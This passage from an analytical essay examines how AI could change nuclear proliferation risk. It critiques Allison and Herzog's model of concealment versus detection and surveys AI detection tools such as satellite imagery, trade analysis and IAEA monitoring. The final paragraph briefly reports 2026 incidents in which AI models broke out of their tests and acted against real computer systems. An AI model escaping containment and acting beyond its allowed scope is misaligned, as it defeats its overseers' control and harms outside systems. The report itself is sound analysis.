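| Doubling time for P | Usual detection | Moonshot | Usual detection, more states tempted | Moonshot, more states tempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 16% | 0.3% | 16% | 0.3% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

The moonshot nearly eliminates the risk when AI improves slowly but barely changes it when AI improves fastest. In the fastest scenario, P overtakes D after about 13 months with the usual detection, and the moonshot delays this by only about four months. Allison and Herzog conclude that in that scenario governments would gain more by controlling the technology, for example by restricting access to AI models' weights, and by giving states fewer reasons to want a bomb.

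### How much the assumptions decide

The results depend heavily on numbers that nobody can check. If D started at 60 instead of 50 in the slowest scenario, the crossing would move from year 6.3 to year 8.3 and the risk over the decade would fall by about half. The fastest scenario starts in 2025 and puts the crossing about 13 months later, so hiding should already have overtaken detection or be about to. Nobody can test whether it has, because P and D can't be measured.

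The ceiling matters even more, because the model uses it to represent limits on nuclear material. A ceiling of 120 lets P climb far above D. If material kept P at or below 40, detection would stay ahead throughout the decade however fast AI improved. Allison and Herzog tested ceilings between 100 and 140, all high enough for P to overtake the usual level of detection. Their tests therefore can't settle the disagreement with specialists who think material is the main barrier.

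They also count an undetected attempt as a risk without estimating whether the state ends up with a working bomb. Iraq's unfinished programme before 1991 would count, for instance.

One of their claims about detection does not follow from the formula. They write that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 per cent would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios. But the undetected share would fall only from 90 to 85 per cent, which would cut the risk by about 6 per cent. The change is still worthwhile.

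The model also gives most of the speed advantage from AI to the state that is hiding. Inspectors and intelligence agencies can use general-purpose AI too, although Allison and Herzog have good reasons to expect delays, including secrecy, lengthy validation and governments' reluctance to let in new equipment. If D followed the same S-curve as P from its higher starting point, P would never overtake it, but the gap would shrink as both approached the ceiling.

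Political motives for building nuclear weapons can change for reasons that have nothing to do with AI, so it is a simplification to assume that they stay constant unless hiding a weapons programme becomes much easier. CSIS (2026), a Washington think tank, interviewed 42 experts, and 40 said that people in their circles often discussed "friendly proliferation", the idea of American allies getting their own nuclear weapons. An ally that built a bomb with American approval might have little need to hide it from Washington, so better detection would do little to stop it.

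### How AI might find a secret programme

Detection focuses on the production of fissile material because it is much easier to see than weapon assembly, which can be done in a small laboratory that looks like many others. AI could therefore help most by finding enrichment plants, reactors and suspicious purchases before a state has enough material for a weapon.

#### Satellite images

Commercial satellites now photograph much of the world every day, producing far more images than analysts can study by eye. Heat sensors may also reveal a working reactor or enrichment plant. Software can search for new buildings, vehicles or changes in temperature, then send the most suspicious images to a person. Allison and Herzog describe early results from combining AI with heat images as promising, but say automatic detection remains difficult because states disguise their sites.

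*Adaptive Block-Based Change-Point Detection for Sparse Spatially Clustered Data* (2025) applies a statistical method to *Sentinel-2* satellite images of Natanz, an Iranian enrichment site, to find when and where new construction took place between December 2019 and July 2024. Iran was building an underground centrifuge assembly plant there, so activity on the surface could give clues to progress below. But dating changes at a site analysts already know about is much easier than finding a secret plant in a country the size of Iran.

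#### Trade and inspections

Intelligence agencies use pattern-recognition software to search trade, shipping and financial records for illicit purchases. A company that suddenly orders unusual metal and precision machines may deserve a closer look, although a proliferator can split orders between companies or buy goods that also have civilian uses. AI might also help proliferators choose how to disguise their purchases.

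The IAEA is applying AI to remote monitoring and inspections. Software can flag unusual events in video from a nuclear site, and a "digital twin", a computer model of the site, can predict what its instruments should read if it is operating as declared. *Online Diversion Detection in Nuclear Fuel Cycles via Multimodal Observations* (Yılmaz, Hou and Hero, 2016) describes an early simulation of an algorithm that learned an enrichment plant's normal behaviour from several kinds of data. The algorithm raised an alarm when new data departed from that pattern, as they might if the plant secretly supplied highly enriched uranium. The simulation demonstrates the method but doesn't establish how well it would catch a real operator who had studied it.

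AI verification tools work best where inspectors already have access. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), the IAEA has no comprehensive, independent way to find undeclared facilities and relies on tips from intelligence agencies. Countries that accept the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement, give inspectors more information and access. AI can help the agency use the information it receives, but it can't give inspectors the right to enter a building.

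#### Nuclear tests

The CTBTO, the organisation that monitors for nuclear tests, uses machine learning to help distinguish explosions from earthquakes. Its network combines measurements of vibrations in the ground, sound in the air and oceans, and traces of radioactive material. The target is to detect a one-kiloton explosion at least 90 per cent of the time, but this applies to the whole network and does not measure what AI adds. The network also cannot detect a bomb that a state develops using simulations and never tests, and AI might improve those simulations.

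#### Targets instead of measurements

The IAEA has a similar target of about 90 per cent for detecting significant diversions of material. Allison and Herzog use this target to help set their formula, but they give no measured success rate for AI at finding secret programmes. Such a rate would be hard to obtain because few secret programmes are known, and an AI model trained on past cases may learn the behaviour of states that were caught.

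Combining different kinds of evidence should help. Suppose software examines images of a million industrial sites, one of which is a secret enrichment plant. It has a 90 per cent chance of flagging the plant and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others, or about 1,000 sites. Suppose a check of trade records has the same 90 per cent success rate and a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. If the errors of the two checks are independent, using both would reduce the innocent sites to about ten, few enough for investigators to visit or watch them all. But the chance that both checks flag the real plant would be only 81 per cent, and a state that hides its purchases well could keep its plant off the list.

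AI can also help to verify treaties. In the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, 59 per cent of those who answered a question on arms control supported using AI for verification, which respondents saw as its clearest benefit in the nuclear field. The survey recorded opinions about what AI could do and didn't test any verification system.

### What AI progress has put in doubt

Bajema and Zarka used evidence from 2025 and earlier, and warned that their conclusions could change quickly. Some of their reasons now look weaker. They argued that AI needs large amounts of relevant data, and Long still relied on a similar argument in early 2026. But GPT-6 Astra later beat its expert benchmark at finding mistakes in unpublished laboratory procedures, which it could not have memorised from public sources. A lack of published instructions may therefore be less of a barrier than the specialists expected.

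Long's argument is stronger for advanced weapons, where designers need results from real explosions to settle fine details, than for a first, crude bomb. The three physicists at Livermore produced a credible design in the 1960s without secret test data, and a capable model might now help less exceptional scientists do similar work.

The interviewees' claim that people who need technical help from AI can't use its answers is also too broad. Anthropic's crop-protection trial provides little evidence about novices, but it suggests that AI can help trained scientists work outside their own field. A state with plenty of engineers but few weapon specialists would need that kind of help.

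Allison and Herzog's slowest scenario no longer describes AI well, because models have moved well past the level of a capable graduate student on several difficult tasks, including breaking into computer networks. But its slow growth in P could still be realistic. Better performance on computer tasks does not necessarily make an enrichment plant easier to hide, and nobody has measured how closely the two are connected.

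Physics makes fissile material necessary for a nuclear weapon, however much AI improves. A state might need six years to build a plant and produce the material, while its designers spend three of those years on the weapon. If AI cut the design work to three months, the programme would still take six years. AI could shorten it only by speeding up the construction of the plant or the production of the material.

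However, part of those six years may be ordinary engineering delay, like the time Pakistan lost to Khan's faulty centrifuge plans. The physical limit is the minimum time and equipment needed to make the material, and past programmes may have needed much more than that. None of these studies estimates how much of the difference AI could eliminate.

A thief doesn't need to build a plant, so his main obstacles are guards, barriers and computer systems. Experts assessed these obstacles at the Frontier Model Forum's workshops in 2025 and in a survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues that closed on 15 July 2026. Later that month, OpenAI disclosed the first of several incidents that summer in which AI models broke out of their tests and acted against real computer systems. A thief would still have to remove the material in person, but experts who judged the risk of theft before these incidents may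 have underestimated how much AI could help him attack the computer systems.
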